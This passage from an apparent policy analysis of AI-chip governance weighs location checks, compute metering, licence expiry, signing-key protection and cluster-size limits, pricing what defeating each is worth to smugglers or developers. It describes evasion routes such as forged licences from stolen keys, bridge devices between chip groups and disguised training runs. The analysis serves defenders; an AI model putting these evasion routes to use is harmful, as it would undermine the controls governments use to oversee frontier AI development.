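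Regulators can close some of these routes with better accounting. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and fine-tunes it with another 1.5 × 10^24. The total exceeds 10^25 only if the rule counts fine-tuning. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted large amounts of fine-tuning, so legislators can write such rules. A guarantee processor that logs outside data could also link the parts of a split run.

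The other routes are harder to close. If reusing a model multiplied a run's count by ten, a run of 10^24 operations would reach the EU's threshold. The example fleet can complete such a run in three days for about $1.4 million, so the rule would catch many small developers. Answers collected from somebody else's model can look like any other text, and customers may run the finished model on chips that have no meter. Where better accounting succeeds, it raises the gain from a false count, just as better enforcement raises the gain from a false location. In the example, closing the distillation route would raise the gain from $4.4 million back to $44 million.

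## Workload licensing: what running without a licence is worth

Defeating a licence check gives a chip owner computing power as well as secrecy, because chips without a required licence can do little or nothing. Faking a location or a chip count adds no computing power, since those chips already run at full speed. How much computing power an owner gains by defeating the licence check depends on what the licence covers.

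### Operating licences and job licences

A chip needs an operating licence to run at all, but it needs a job licence only for a particular kind of job, such as a very large training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes both for chips with a guarantee processor. A government might give a job licence to any developer that had passed an audit, or insist on signing each large run separately. CNAS compares operating licences to the product keys that unlock commercial software, and suggests using them against owners who obtained chips in breach of export controls or who refuse a legally required check.

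Both kinds of licence work by expiring. The owner controls everything that reaches the chip and can block a command to stop, so Petrie and colleagues consider expiry the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely. If the owner blocks a renewal, the licence expires and the chip switches off.

### How a chip uses up a licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an operating licence that manufacturers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence specifies a number of clock cycles, the ID of one chip and a licence number.

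1. The owner sends the regulator the IDs of the chips. If the regulator approves, it signs licences for each chip with its private key, and the manufacturer can deliver the files.
2. When the chip starts up or finishes its last licence, it looks for a new one in its memory. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used, that the allowance is sensible and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
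3. The chip records the licence number permanently, so the owner can't use the same file twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection for any of this. The example licence in the paper allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about a week at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second. A chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current allowance.

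The permanent record limits how short the licences can be. On existing chips, the memory suited to this record may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If a chip could record 60 licences over a five-year life, each licence would have to last a month. A smuggler who diverted the example fleet of 10,000 chips just after a renewal would get $14.4 million worth of computing before the chips stopped, compared with $3.4 million if licences lasted a week. Owners could also stockpile licences in case they were later refused new ones. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

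Petrie's later design, the embedded off-switch, replaces the single check with thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block has its own allowance and controls an essential function of the chip, such as part of its addition or the routing of its data.

1. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a random number, and the owner passes it to the regulator.
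3. The regulator signs a licence that works only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance and counts down as it works. At zero it stops, and the missing piece spoils the whole chip's calculations.

Every request is new, so the chip doesn't have to remember old licences. In the main version it doesn't store any secrets either, so an attacker has none to copy. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. However, the regulator has more to do. With 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day, which Petrie assumes in one calculation, it would have to produce 20 million signatures a day for the example fleet, or about 230 a second.

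Petrie's firmware design is a minimal version of offline licensing, which RAND and CNAS both proposed earlier in 2024. O'Gara and colleagues divide any such scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttling action, which is whatever the chip does when the licence runs out. The firmware design halts the chip, whereas RAND's version, as Ansari reports, slows it to 1% of its normal performance. If the example fleet were throttled to that level, its owner would still have the computing power of 100 full-speed chips, enough for a small fine-tuning job if the owner can spread the work across so many slow chips.

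The throttling action could also restrict just one capability, such as memory transfers. That would slow some jobs more than others, so an operating licence could partly substitute for a job licence without having to identify the job. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) tested this on a simulated A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU. Making one of the chip's shared memories respond eight times more slowly cut the speed at which a language model generates text by 80%, but hardly affected how fast it reads a prompt. Shrinking that memory to an eighth of its size had roughly the opposite effect.

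Ma and Forzani prefer slowing a chip gradually to shutting it down, because a shutdown also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. But they designed their controls mainly to restrain a misbehaving AI model, and they assume that nobody can alter the chip. That assumption is reasonable if the attacker is software, but much less so if the attacker owns the chip. In one version, an outside authority signals the chip to slow down, and the owner could try to block that signal.

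### The gain from defeating an operating licence

Suppose the example fleet has no valid licence and the chips fall to 1% of their speed. If a hundredth of the speed is worth a hundredth of the price, the gain from defeating the licence check is:

G = $175.2 million − $1.8 million = $173.4 million a year

That is about $17,300 per chip, and each additional chip adds the same amount. Faking the location of the same fleet was worth $53 million when it removed a 30% chance of losing the chips. Defeating the licence is worth over three times as much because the licence stops every unlicensed chip, whereas a location report only sometimes leads to a seizure.

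Running costs reduce the gain a little. If each chip and its cooling use a kilowatt, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the fleet's electricity costs $8.8 million a year and the gain falls to about $165 million.

An owner whom the regulator has refused a licence may still have a lawful use for the chips. If the owner could lease them to an approved company for $1.50 per chip-hour, the lease would be worth $131 million, and running the chips without a licence would gain only $44 million more. A smuggler can't easily do this, since the transfer would reveal where the chips came from. Smugglers, whom the licence is meant to stop, therefore have the most to gain from evading it. If the 450,000 chips that smugglers are thought to have taken into China in 2024 and 2025 had needed operating licences, a way around them would have been worth $7.8 billion a year.

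A smuggler may be able to lie on the licence application instead of breaking the chip's licensing mechanism. Petrie notes that smuggled chips would need false applications to keep running, and that a regulator who found chips missing in a random inspection could stop renewing their licences. A shell company that fools the regulator at each renewal gains as much with some paperwork as it would by defeating the mechanism. If renewal depends on a location check, faking the location achieves the same result.

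The designer can make breaking the licence less valuable by letting unlicensed chips do more. Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline of uses that are always allowed, which might include work on small clusters, common scientific simulations, or running an approved AI model with its safeguards in place. Most chips that serve customers might then never need an operating licence, and only owners who wanted to develop models would apply. If the baseline uses earned $1.60 per chip-hour, breaking the licence on the example fleet would be worth 40 cents per chip-hour, or $35 million a year instead of $173 million.

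That is a very large reduction for a change that places no burden on honest owners. But nobody can reliably force an owner to update the baseline, so a loophole in it may last as long as the chips. An approved model may also prove more dangerous than the authorities thought when they approved it.

### The gain from defeating a job licence

A chip without a job licence can still earn money, so only the difference in value between the forbidden job and the best permitted one counts. Suppose a developer wants to use the example fleet for a 100-day training run that requires a licence. The finished model would be worth $80 million to the developer. Renting out the chips for those 100 days would bring in:

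10,000 chips × 2,400 hours × $2 = $48 million

Defeating the job licence is therefore worth $32 million. For a government that valued the same model at $1 billion, it would be worth $952 million, far more than a year's rental value for the whole fleet. The gain from defeating a job licence varies much more between attackers than the gain from defeating an operating licence on chips they would rent out.

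The developer could also disguise the run as permitted work. Petrie and colleagues warn that a chip may be unable to detect whether a network it is training is a complete model or one part of a larger system. They expect a system made of small parts to perform worse, so matching a single model's performance would take more computing. If it took 30% more, the developer would pay an extra $14.4 million. Defeating the licence would then save the developer only that $14.4 million, because it could have disguised the run instead.

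| Licence on the example fleet | Value of the best use with the licence working | Gain from defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Operating licence, 1% speed without it | $1.8 million | $173 million |
| Operating licence, 20% speed without it | $35 million | $140 million |
| Operating licence with a baseline worth $1.60 per chip-hour | $140 million | $35 million |
| Job licence for a 100-day run worth $80 million | $48 million | $32 million |
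| The same job licence when the developer can disguise the run | $65.6 million | $14.4 million |

The figures for the operating licence cover a year, and those for the job licence cover 100 days.

A low gain doesn't always mean a licence is safe. In the last row, the developer has little reason to attack the chip because the rule is easy to evade. As with metering, closing off the evasion would raise the gain, here towards $32 million.

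### Altering chips or stealing the signing key

An attacker can target the chips or the licence issuer. Petrie considers it most important to prevent attacks that are cheap to apply to thousands of chips, and expects many attackers to be unable to make delicate physical alterations. At a value of $17,300 per chip per year, altering chips one at a time pays only if each alteration costs less than that, before counting the cost of developing the technique and the risk of being caught.

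Embedded off-switches are meant to make each alteration much more expensive. Defenders of computer systems usually have to stop every attack. Petrie argues that thousands of independent blocks reverse this, because the attacker has to get past the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. If an attacker must disable all the blocks and has a 99.9% chance of disabling each one harmlessly, about 37% of chips with 1,000 blocks would survive, and the attacker would ruin 17,000 chips to get 10,000 working ones. With 10,000 blocks, fewer than one chip in 20,000 would survive. The calculation assumes that failures are independent. A design flaw shared by all the blocks would be much more useful to the attacker, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip.

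None of these protections help if the attacker has the issuer's signing key, because anyone with the key can produce licences that every chip accepts as genuine, at almost no cost per chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes offline licensing as a "pause button" for AI development, calls forged licences a major enforcement risk. Stealing the key takes espionage or a corrupt insider rather than a hardware laboratory, so the chip's tamper resistance doesn't prevent it.

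The manufacturer's signing key is just as sensitive in the firmware design, since an attacker who had it could install firmware with no licence check. An employee could also defeat the check by slipping a flaw into an official release. A flawed release remains useful to attackers on every chip whose owner hasn't installed a later one.

A stolen key is worth nothing to an owner who can get licences anyway. Suppose one issuer's key covers a million chips, of which 5% are stolen, smuggled or refused a licence. The key would let those 50,000 chips run, which would be worth about $867 million a year to their owners. Petrie proposes separate keys for separate batches of chips. With 20 batches and the unlicensed chips spread evenly among them, each key would be worth about $43 million a year, and a thief would have to steal all 20 to get the full amount. Separate keys only help if the issuer stores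 them in different places, under different people's control.

The theft may also be hard to notice. A forged licence doesn't alter the chip, so an inspector who looks for damage will find none. In the firmware design, the chip's record of used licences could expose the fraud. If the regulator has issued 12 licences for a chip and the chip has recorded licence number 40, somebody else has been signing them. But the inspector needs access to the chip to check its record, and is unlikely to get it if the chip is in a smuggler's data centre.

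Replacing the key after a theft is difficult in both of Petrie's designs. In the firmware design, the manufacturer can put a new public key into an update, but an owner with forged licences has no reason to install it. The embedded design builds the public key into the circuit so that nobody, including the regulator, can change it. The thief could keep licensing those chips for the rest of their working lives.

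Petrie recommends keeping signing keys in specialised security hardware and requiring several parties to cooperate to use them. Frequent licensing makes the keys harder to protect. A government that signs licences once a month can keep its key in a vault, but a system that signs 230 times a second has to run constantly and accept outside requests. The issuer also needs backup copies in several places, because losing every copy would permanently disable the chips, and each backup gives a thief another target.

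### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has tried something like a job licence before. In February 2021 it launched the RTX 3060, a gaming card whose software detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut mining speed by about half. Miners were buying up gaming cards, and NVIDIA wanted them to buy a separate line of mining products. Within weeks, it accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit on some cards. Later that year, it put a revised limit on other models. By May 2022, about 15 months after the launch, miners could download software that restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limit no longer had a purpose.

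For a miner, the gain from defeating the limit was at most half of the card's Ethereum income. Assuming a card could earn $4 a day without the limit, the limit cost its owner $2 a day, or $730 a year. That is less than a twentieth of what an operating licence is worth on an AI chip. The gain could be even lower, because the miner could mine a different currency or sell the card to a gamer. But there were enough cards to make a reusable break worth finding, and once someone published the software, using it cost almost nothing.

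The case is a fair warning about job licences that depend on software recognising one kind of work, but it is weaker evidence about operating licences. Petrie expected licensing firmware to be simpler to build than the mining limit because it doesn't have to distinguish between jobs. A gaming card also never needed anything from NVIDIA after the sale, so its owner could refuse every update and keep the card running. If an AI chip needs a new licence each month, the issuer can demand an update at each renewal, at least until someone defeats the licence check.

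The attackers would also differ from the miners. Miners had little to fear from being caught, while a large cloud company could lose its access to new chips. But a state that wanted 100,000 unlicensed AI chips could spend far more on breaking the licensing than the miners spent on their break, and it wouldn't have to publish its method.

### The kill-switch objection

A government that can withhold licences can shut down chips in other countries. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator worried that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and that it demanded an explanation of their "backdoor safety risks". According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for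 tracking features and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature.

NVIDIA denied that its chips contain any backdoor that would let someone access or control them remotely. A few days later, it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The statement lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems among the things that depend on its GPUs.

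The Chinese regulator's technical claim is partly right. Petrie concluded from public documents that the H100 already had the main security features that a licence check needs. But that doesn't mean the chip contains a licence check, and the regulator's statement relied on unnamed experts.

NVIDIA's safety argument is strong against putting licences on every GPU but weaker against putting them only on AI chips. CNAS would use these mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips already subject to export controls, which excludes the GPU in a scanner. But hospitals and airports do use software that runs in data centres, and an outage would be expensive even if it didn't affect them. Each day without licences would cost the example fleet $480,000 in lost computing, and would cost a fleet of a million chips $48 million.

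Those losses would attract a different sort of attacker, who wants to stop other people's chips and could try to destroy the signing keys or cut off the licensing service. Longer licences protect against this, since an owner with three weeks of allowance left can keep running through a ten-day failure. But they also let stolen and smuggled chips run for longer, so the issuer has to balance the two risks.

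Supporters of licensing reply that buyers might get chips they couldn't otherwise have. Petrie suggests that a licence check could let NVIDIA sell to customers whom export rules would exclude, and CNAS thinks on-chip controls could replace some broad sales bans that hurt American firms. These buyers would be choosing between a chip that the US government can stop and no American chip at all. Many companies might accept the restricted chip, but a government that expects a confrontation with the United States has good reason not to build its economy on such chips.

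Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept one authority having that much leverage. Events since 2025 support this. NVIDIA has since required location checks at neoclouds abroad but has not embraced remote control. The Chip Security Act does not require kill switches, and the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Act, wrote that it doesn't want them in chips. Location checks have a good chance of becoming American law in December 2026, while operating licences have few prominent supporters outside the research literature.

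### Sharing control of licences

Several states could share the power to issue licences, so that no single government could shut down everyone else's chips. Petrie and colleagues describe versions in which a chip accepts a licence from any one of a group of governments, or only a licence that a majority or all of them have signed. This choice affects how easily the chips can be stopped and how easily a thief can run them without permission.

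Take three governments, and suppose that each has a 5% chance per year of losing its key to a thief and a 10% chance of refusing or failing to sign a given renewal. If these events are independent, the chances are:

| Signatures needed | Thieves get enough keys within a year | The chips get no licence at a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 14% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27% |

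Requiring two signatures looks like the best compromise here. It cuts the risk of theft by a factor of seven compared with one government's key, and no single government can stop the chips. Real failures would not be fully independent, since the three governments might buy the same security hardware or quarrel over the same crisis. Two of them could also collude to license whatever they liked or to cut off the third.

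Nobody has built a system for AI chips in which several parties share control of licensing. In April 2026, Ansari rated shared control of training runs as speculative. Designers would still have to decide who manages the keys, which governments take part and what happens when one of them doesn't respond. O'Gara and colleagues also list licensing by several parties as a subject for further research. Petrie and colleagues would like governments to be able to prove to each other which licences they have issued. A chip can easily prove that it has received a licence, but it is harder to prove that no government has issued one.

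Shared control fits a treaty better than it fits export controls. Under a treaty that sets the same limit for every member, all the signatories have a reason to withhold licences from anyone who exceeds it. American export rules aim to keep advanced chips away from China in particular. If China held one of three keys and any one signature was enough, it could license smuggled chips itself. If all three had to sign, China could stop chips from running in American data centres. The United States would therefore have to leave China out, and the Chinese government would have the same objection to the chips it had in 2025.

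## Cluster-size limits: what linking more chips is worth

A chip under a cluster-size limit runs at full speed but can exchange data quickly with only a small group of other chips. An attacker who defeats the limit gains the difference between what the chips can do as one tightly linked cluster and the best they can do in separate groups. New training methods are shrinking that difference, and researchers disagree about whether the limits are still worth building.

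### Why training needs fast links

Developers train a large model by giving copies of it to many groups of chips. In the standard method, called data-parallel training, each step works like this:

1. Each group runs its copy on a different batch of examples and works out a gradient, which is a list of small corrections with one number for every parameter in the model.
2. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
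3. Every group applies the average, so the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

Exchanging the gradients requires moving a lot of data. Scher and Thiergart calculate how much for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on groups of 128 H100s. The gradient has 405 billion numbers of two bytes each, or about 810 gigabytes, and each training step took about 6.2 seconds. Each group therefore had to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second.

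Running the finished model takes far less bandwidth than training it, because only text goes in and out. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of 128 chips would need at most 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less than for training. A regulator can set a limit between the two figures, and an inspector can check compliance without seeing the owner's code, model or data.

The chips inside a group also need fast links, because they split one copy of the model between them and constantly exchange intermediate results. A cluster-size limit does not restrict those links.

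### Ways to limit a cluster

RAND's proposal for a fixed pod, the Fixed Set, requires someone to authorise its chips in advance. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chips use their root of trust to test for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the group, and stop working if they find any. Repairs are awkward because someone would have to authorise each replacement chip. If one chip in ten failed each year (an invented rate), the owner of the example fleet would have to replace about 19 a week.

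Suppose the connection outside the set is limited to less than 1 gigabyte per second. The effect depends on whether the limit applies to each chip or to the whole set. If each of 128 chips may send 1 gigabyte per second, together they can send 128 gigabytes per second, almost as much as Llama's training needed. Exchanging gradients would take about as long as the computing, so at worst training would run at half speed. If all 128 chips must share 1 gigabyte per second, each exchange takes 13.5 minutes and the chips spend over 99% of their time waiting.

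Scher and Thiergart would put the limit in the networking equipment, so it would also work for chips already in use. A physical switch would give each group of chips either a normal connection of 400 gigabits a second or a very slow one of 1 megabit a second. Inspectors and security cameras would monitor the switch. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than two years. Each group might also need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, since a hidden device as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for some kinds of training.

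A connection that slow would also burden honest owners. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a group's memory would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a fast connection from time to time, perhaps once every 48 hours. The groups could also exchange training updates during that window, but they would have done about 28,000 training steps since the previous window.

Encryption offers a more flexible limit. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure called encrypted cluster formation for chips with guarantee processors:

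1. The owner declares which chips will send data to which others, giving the ID of each.
2. Each chip's guarantee processor lists the devices its chip needs to reach and asks an outside authority for permission.
3. If the authority approves, it sends back a certificate and the public keys of those devices.
4. The processor generates a random session key and sends an encrypted copy to each approved device.
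5. The approved devices use the session key to read the data that follows. Any other chip receives only scrambled data.

The authority can cap the number of chips, the speed of their connections or how long they stay linked. In another version, each processor looks up the public keys in a local table, but then nobody outside has to approve the cluster.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fastest links would take roughly 3% of its computing power, or about $5 million a year for the example fleet. Dedicated circuits could reduce this overhead. But all the devices that receive data from one chip share a session key, so an attacker who compromises one of them can read what that chip sends and may be able to imitate the chip.

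### The gain on the example fleet

Suppose the owner wants to train large models and the limit costs a share s of the fleet's useful output. If the value of the work is proportional to output, the gain from defeating the limit is:

G = s × $175.2 million

| Output lost under the limit | Gain for the fleet | Gain per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9 million | $876 |
| 20% | $35 million | $3,504 |
| 80% | $140 million | $14,016 |

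The figure in the last row is too high for an owner who can use the chips for something else. If the chips could earn $1.80 an hour answering customers' questions within their groups, the owner would switch to that work and lose only 20 cents per chip-hour. Defeating the limit would then be worth $17.5 million.

For an owner who needs the model, $140 million may be too low an estimate of the gain. Losing 80% of output turns a 100-day run into a 500-day run, and by then rivals may have a much better model. If the delay makes the run pointless, or the limit makes it impossible, the gain from defeating the limit is the full value of the run, minus what the chips would otherwise have earned.

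An attacker gets none of that value until they link enough chips for the run. The example fleet is too small for a frontier run, so its owner would have to pool chips with others who had also defeated the limit. Until then, the owner gains only from smaller runs.

However, the attacker may not have to alter every chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could act as bridges between groups, which could make this limit much cheaper to defeat than functions that work chip by chip. The example fleet has about 78 groups of 128 chips. At $4,000 per chip, altering all 10,000 would cost $40 million, more than the $35 million gain in the middle row. Altering one device in each group would cost $312,000. A bridge can't carry as much data as 128 open links, so the attacker might recover only part of the lost output, but even a small part would cover the $312,000.

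Bridges are also harder to find by inspecting chips at random. If 78 of 10,000 devices are altered, ten checks have only about a 7% chance of finding one. Inspectors would do better to examine the connections between groups.

### The H800 and DeepSeek-V3

The United States has already tried to hold back AI training by restricting link speed. Its October 2022 export rule covered chips that were both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. NVIDIA then made the H800 for the Chinese market. It performed AI calculations as fast as the H100, but its links to other chips in the same server ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

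In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained DeepSeek-V3, a model close to the best of its time, on 2,048 H800s. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 each. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that the chips could exchange data while computing, and limited how many servers each piece of text could be sent to. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication.

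Those 20 units are about 15% of the chip. If DeepSeek set them aside only because of the slower links, the links cost it about $840,000 of the $5.6 million. That estimate is probably too high, because H100 owners also use some computing power for communication, but it leaves out the engineers' time, which may have cost more. Still, a developer in DeepSeek's position would have had little reason to spend millions of dollars restoring the missing link speed.

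The case is weaker evidence against a strict limit, because the H800's links were hundreds of times faster than the proposed 1 gigabyte a second. NVIDIA had not slowed the connections between servers, and DeepSeek could link as many chips as it could buy. DeepSeek's success does suggest that a mild restriction hinders a skilled developer only a little. DeepSeek also published its methods, so other developers with slow links could copy them. In October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek-V3 came out, the Commerce Department stopped using link speed to decide which chips needed a licence, and the H800 came under the controls.

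### Training over slow links

Groups of chips can also train together over much slower connections if they exchange data less often. The best-known method for this is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023:

1. Every group starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on different data for H steps, without contacting the others.
2. Each group works out how far its copy has moved from the starting point.
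3. The groups average these changes and use the result to update the shared model.
4. Each group takes a new copy of the shared model and starts again.

If H is 100, the groups exchange data a hundredth as often as in standard training. They can also compress what they send, for instance by leaving out the smallest changes and rounding the rest. Scher and Thiergart roughly estimate that compression could cut the data sent by another factor of 100, for a total reduction of 10,000 times.

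The table applies these savings to Llama 3.1 405B in groups of 128 chips that share one outside connection. It assumes that the chips wait while data moves and that the model learns equally well with each method. The gain is for the example fleet over a year, if its owner has no use for the chips except training.

| Method | Computing between exchanges | Exchange at 1 gigabyte/s | Gain from defeating that limit | Exchange at 1 megabit/s |
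|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2 seconds | 13.5 minutes | $174 million | 75 days |
| Exchange every 100 steps | 10 minutes | 13.5 minutes | $99 million | 75 days |
| The same with 100-fold compression | 10 minutes | 8 seconds | $2 million | 18 hours |

With both savings, a limit of 1 gigabyte a second reduces the fleet's output by only about 1%, so the owner would gain little by defeating it, but a limit of 1 megabit a second still slows training about a hundredfold.

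Small models seem to learn about as well this way as with standard training. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, fitted formulas for how DiLoCo's results change with model size. To their surprise, the formulas predicted that DiLoCo would often outperform standard training on the same amount of text. When they tested larger models, it did, using less than a hundredth of the communication.

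Google DeepMind has since removed the need for the groups to stay synchronized. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one at each step, in the background, without waiting for groups that have fallen behind. A model with 5 billion parameters trained this way in eight groups averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1 for standard training, and did as well as standard training on image tests. Models with up to 9 billion parameters also matched standard training.

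Looser links could be an advantage in very large clusters, where some chip is always failing. Douillard and colleagues simulated failures among 1.2 million chips and found that eight separate groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a single cluster that had to stop and reconfigure after each failure. On those figures, a developer would divide the chips even without a cluster-size limit. But each of the eight groups would contain 150,000 chips, more than such a limit would allow.

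In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report training a 72-billion-parameter model over the ordinary internet. As of March 2026, they knew of no larger model trained this way. It learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, most with eight B200s, over connections that could receive at most 500 megabits a second and send at most 110. After every 20 minutes of computing, they exchanged updates for an average of 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

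That is a big improvement on INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, whose chips were computing 82.1% of the time. If waiting were the only cost, the example fleet would lose $31 million a year at INTELLECT-1's rate and less than $10 million at Covenant-72B's.

Besides making chips wait, slow links may reduce how much a model learns from each calculation. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a broad knowledge test, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored lower than Llama 2 on a test of everyday reasoning, at 80.6% against 84.3%. The models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of slow links. Llama 2 also dates from 2023 and is far less capable than a frontier model of late 2026.

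### Do better algorithms make the limit not worth attacking?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls the long-term value of fixed sets "increasingly questionable" because of these advances, and recommends them only alongside measures that limit total computing. O'Gara and colleagues also expect better distributed training to hurt cluster-size limits more than licensing or location checks. An owner who can train nearly as well under the limit gains little by defeating it. The regulator could then spend less on tamper resistance, but the limit would also protect very little.

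For a limit of 1 gigabyte a second shared by 128 chips, I think this argument is mostly right.

Such a connection could easily carry the compressed updates from the Covenant-72B run, since the participants' own connections were at least 16 times slower. The argument is much less certain to hold for frontier models and stricter limits.

No published run of this kind comes anywhere near the frontier. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations. That is a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and the example fleet could do it in a day and a half. Google DeepMind's tests mostly used eight groups and Covenant-72B used up to 20, while the example fleet would have 78 groups of 128 chips. A run on 145,000 chips would have more than 1,100. Averaging the work of that many groups may help much less than averaging the work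 of eight, but we can't tell from the published results.

Each group must also hold a complete copy of the model. A group of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes of memory. If training takes 16 bytes per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the group has room for at most 640 billion parameters. An owner could split a larger model between groups, but the groups would have to exchange intermediate results for every token. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, at 1 megabit a second, such a run would process 12.5 tokens a second. Even if compression made it 100 times faster, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training. At 1 gigabyte a second, the same compression would remove the bottleneck.

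Regulators can respond to better algorithms by tightening the limit, but only up to a point. Standard training needs about 1.5 million times as much data as running the model. Scher and Thiergart assume savings that cut this ratio by a factor of 10,000, to about 150. If training methods cut it by another factor of 150, which they think is unlikely, no limit could stop training without also slowing ordinary text services. Text also compresses well, perhaps to less than one bit per token instead of the 17 they assume, so regulators could tighten the limit somewhat further.

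A limit on cluster size is easiest to tighten when it is set in the networking equipment. A speed fixed in the chip at manufacture stays the same for the chip's working life, while training methods keep improving. But because anyone can readjust the networking equipment, a government leaving a treaty can restore full speed almost at once.

A tighter limit also interferes more with honest owners' work. Models that produce images or video send far more data than text models, and climate simulations on AI chips also need fast links. Ansari found no quantitative study of which speeds would prevent frontier training without disrupting this work. Scher and Thiergart offer their figure of 1 megabit a second only as an illustration.

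Tightening the limit also gives owners more reason to attack it. In the table, an owner who uses both savings would gain $2 million a year by defeating the looser limit, but could gain up to $174 million by defeating the stricter one, which would otherwise cut the fleet's training output by about 99%. A regulator who tightens the limit to keep up with better algorithms therefore needs to strengthen the limit's protection at the same time.

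### Inference and AI-run research

A group of 128 chips can serve a large text model efficiently, so a limit of that size does little to restrict owners who run models instead of training them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a limit of four chips could also make the largest models harder to run. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while four H100s have 320 gigabytes of memory in total. But an attacker could switch to a smaller model.

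Reinforcement learning is somewhere in between, because the groups that generate attempts regularly need new copies of the model as it improves. Copying Llama 3.1 405B takes only 13.5 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second. At 1 megabit a second, with a fast connection only once every 48 hours, the groups would be using a model up to two days old unless the owner found a way to send much smaller updates. Scher and Thiergart also warn that generating training data, which is inference, could come to dominate the cost of training. The limit would then not affect most of the work.

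AI-run research needs many experiments, and most can be small. At 40% utilisation, a group of 128 chips performs about 3 × 10^22 operations in a week, three times as many as the fine-tuning job considered earlier requires. The example fleet could run 78 experiments of that size at once without breaking the limit. The only difficulty for its owner would be testing whether an idea still worked in a much larger model.

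For an owner who runs a mix of jobs, the gain is therefore modest. Suppose the example fleet spends half its time on inference, 40% on experiments that fit within a group and 10% on large training runs. If the limit cuts the output of the large runs by 80%, the fleet loses 8% of its total output. Defeating the limit is then worth $14 million a year, compared with $173 million for defeating an operating licence on the same chips.

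## How strong the protection of each function needs to be

On the example fleet, faking the chips' location was worth $53 million a year to an attacker, and defeating the operating licence was worth $173 million. This suggests that the licence check needs about three times as much protection as the location check. But if both functions rely on the same root of trust, an attacker who breaks it to defeat the licence can also fake the location without further work.

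### What the functions share

Location replies and operation counts depend on the chip's secret key, and licence checks depend on its start-up code. The key and the code are both part of the root of trust. CNAS sketches a design in which one hardened security module checks the chip's firmware and licence, and stops the chip if either is out of date. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single secure processor beside each AI chip. Depending on its firmware, this processor could enforce a licence, a cap on operations or a maximum cluster size.

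Sharing the root saves money and lets governments add rules later. The damage from an attack then depends on which part of the root fails. A stolen secret key defeats location verification and metering. If the cluster-size limit relies on encrypted links, another device with the key may also join a cluster. The key doesn't help an attacker defeat a licence check, which uses the issuer's public key. An attacker who gets past the start-up checks can defeat all four functions.

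Suppose breaking the root costs $8,000 per chip. That is enough to protect location verification for a year, since a false location is worth about $5,300 per chip. The manufacturer then adds an operating licence that relies on the same root. Defeating the licence is worth $17,300 per chip, so attackers will now pay the $8,000, and location verification fails too, even though nobody changed it. The shared root must therefore be strong enough to protect whichever function is worth the most to defeat. It may have to be stronger if two functions block the same job, since breaking the root gets past both.

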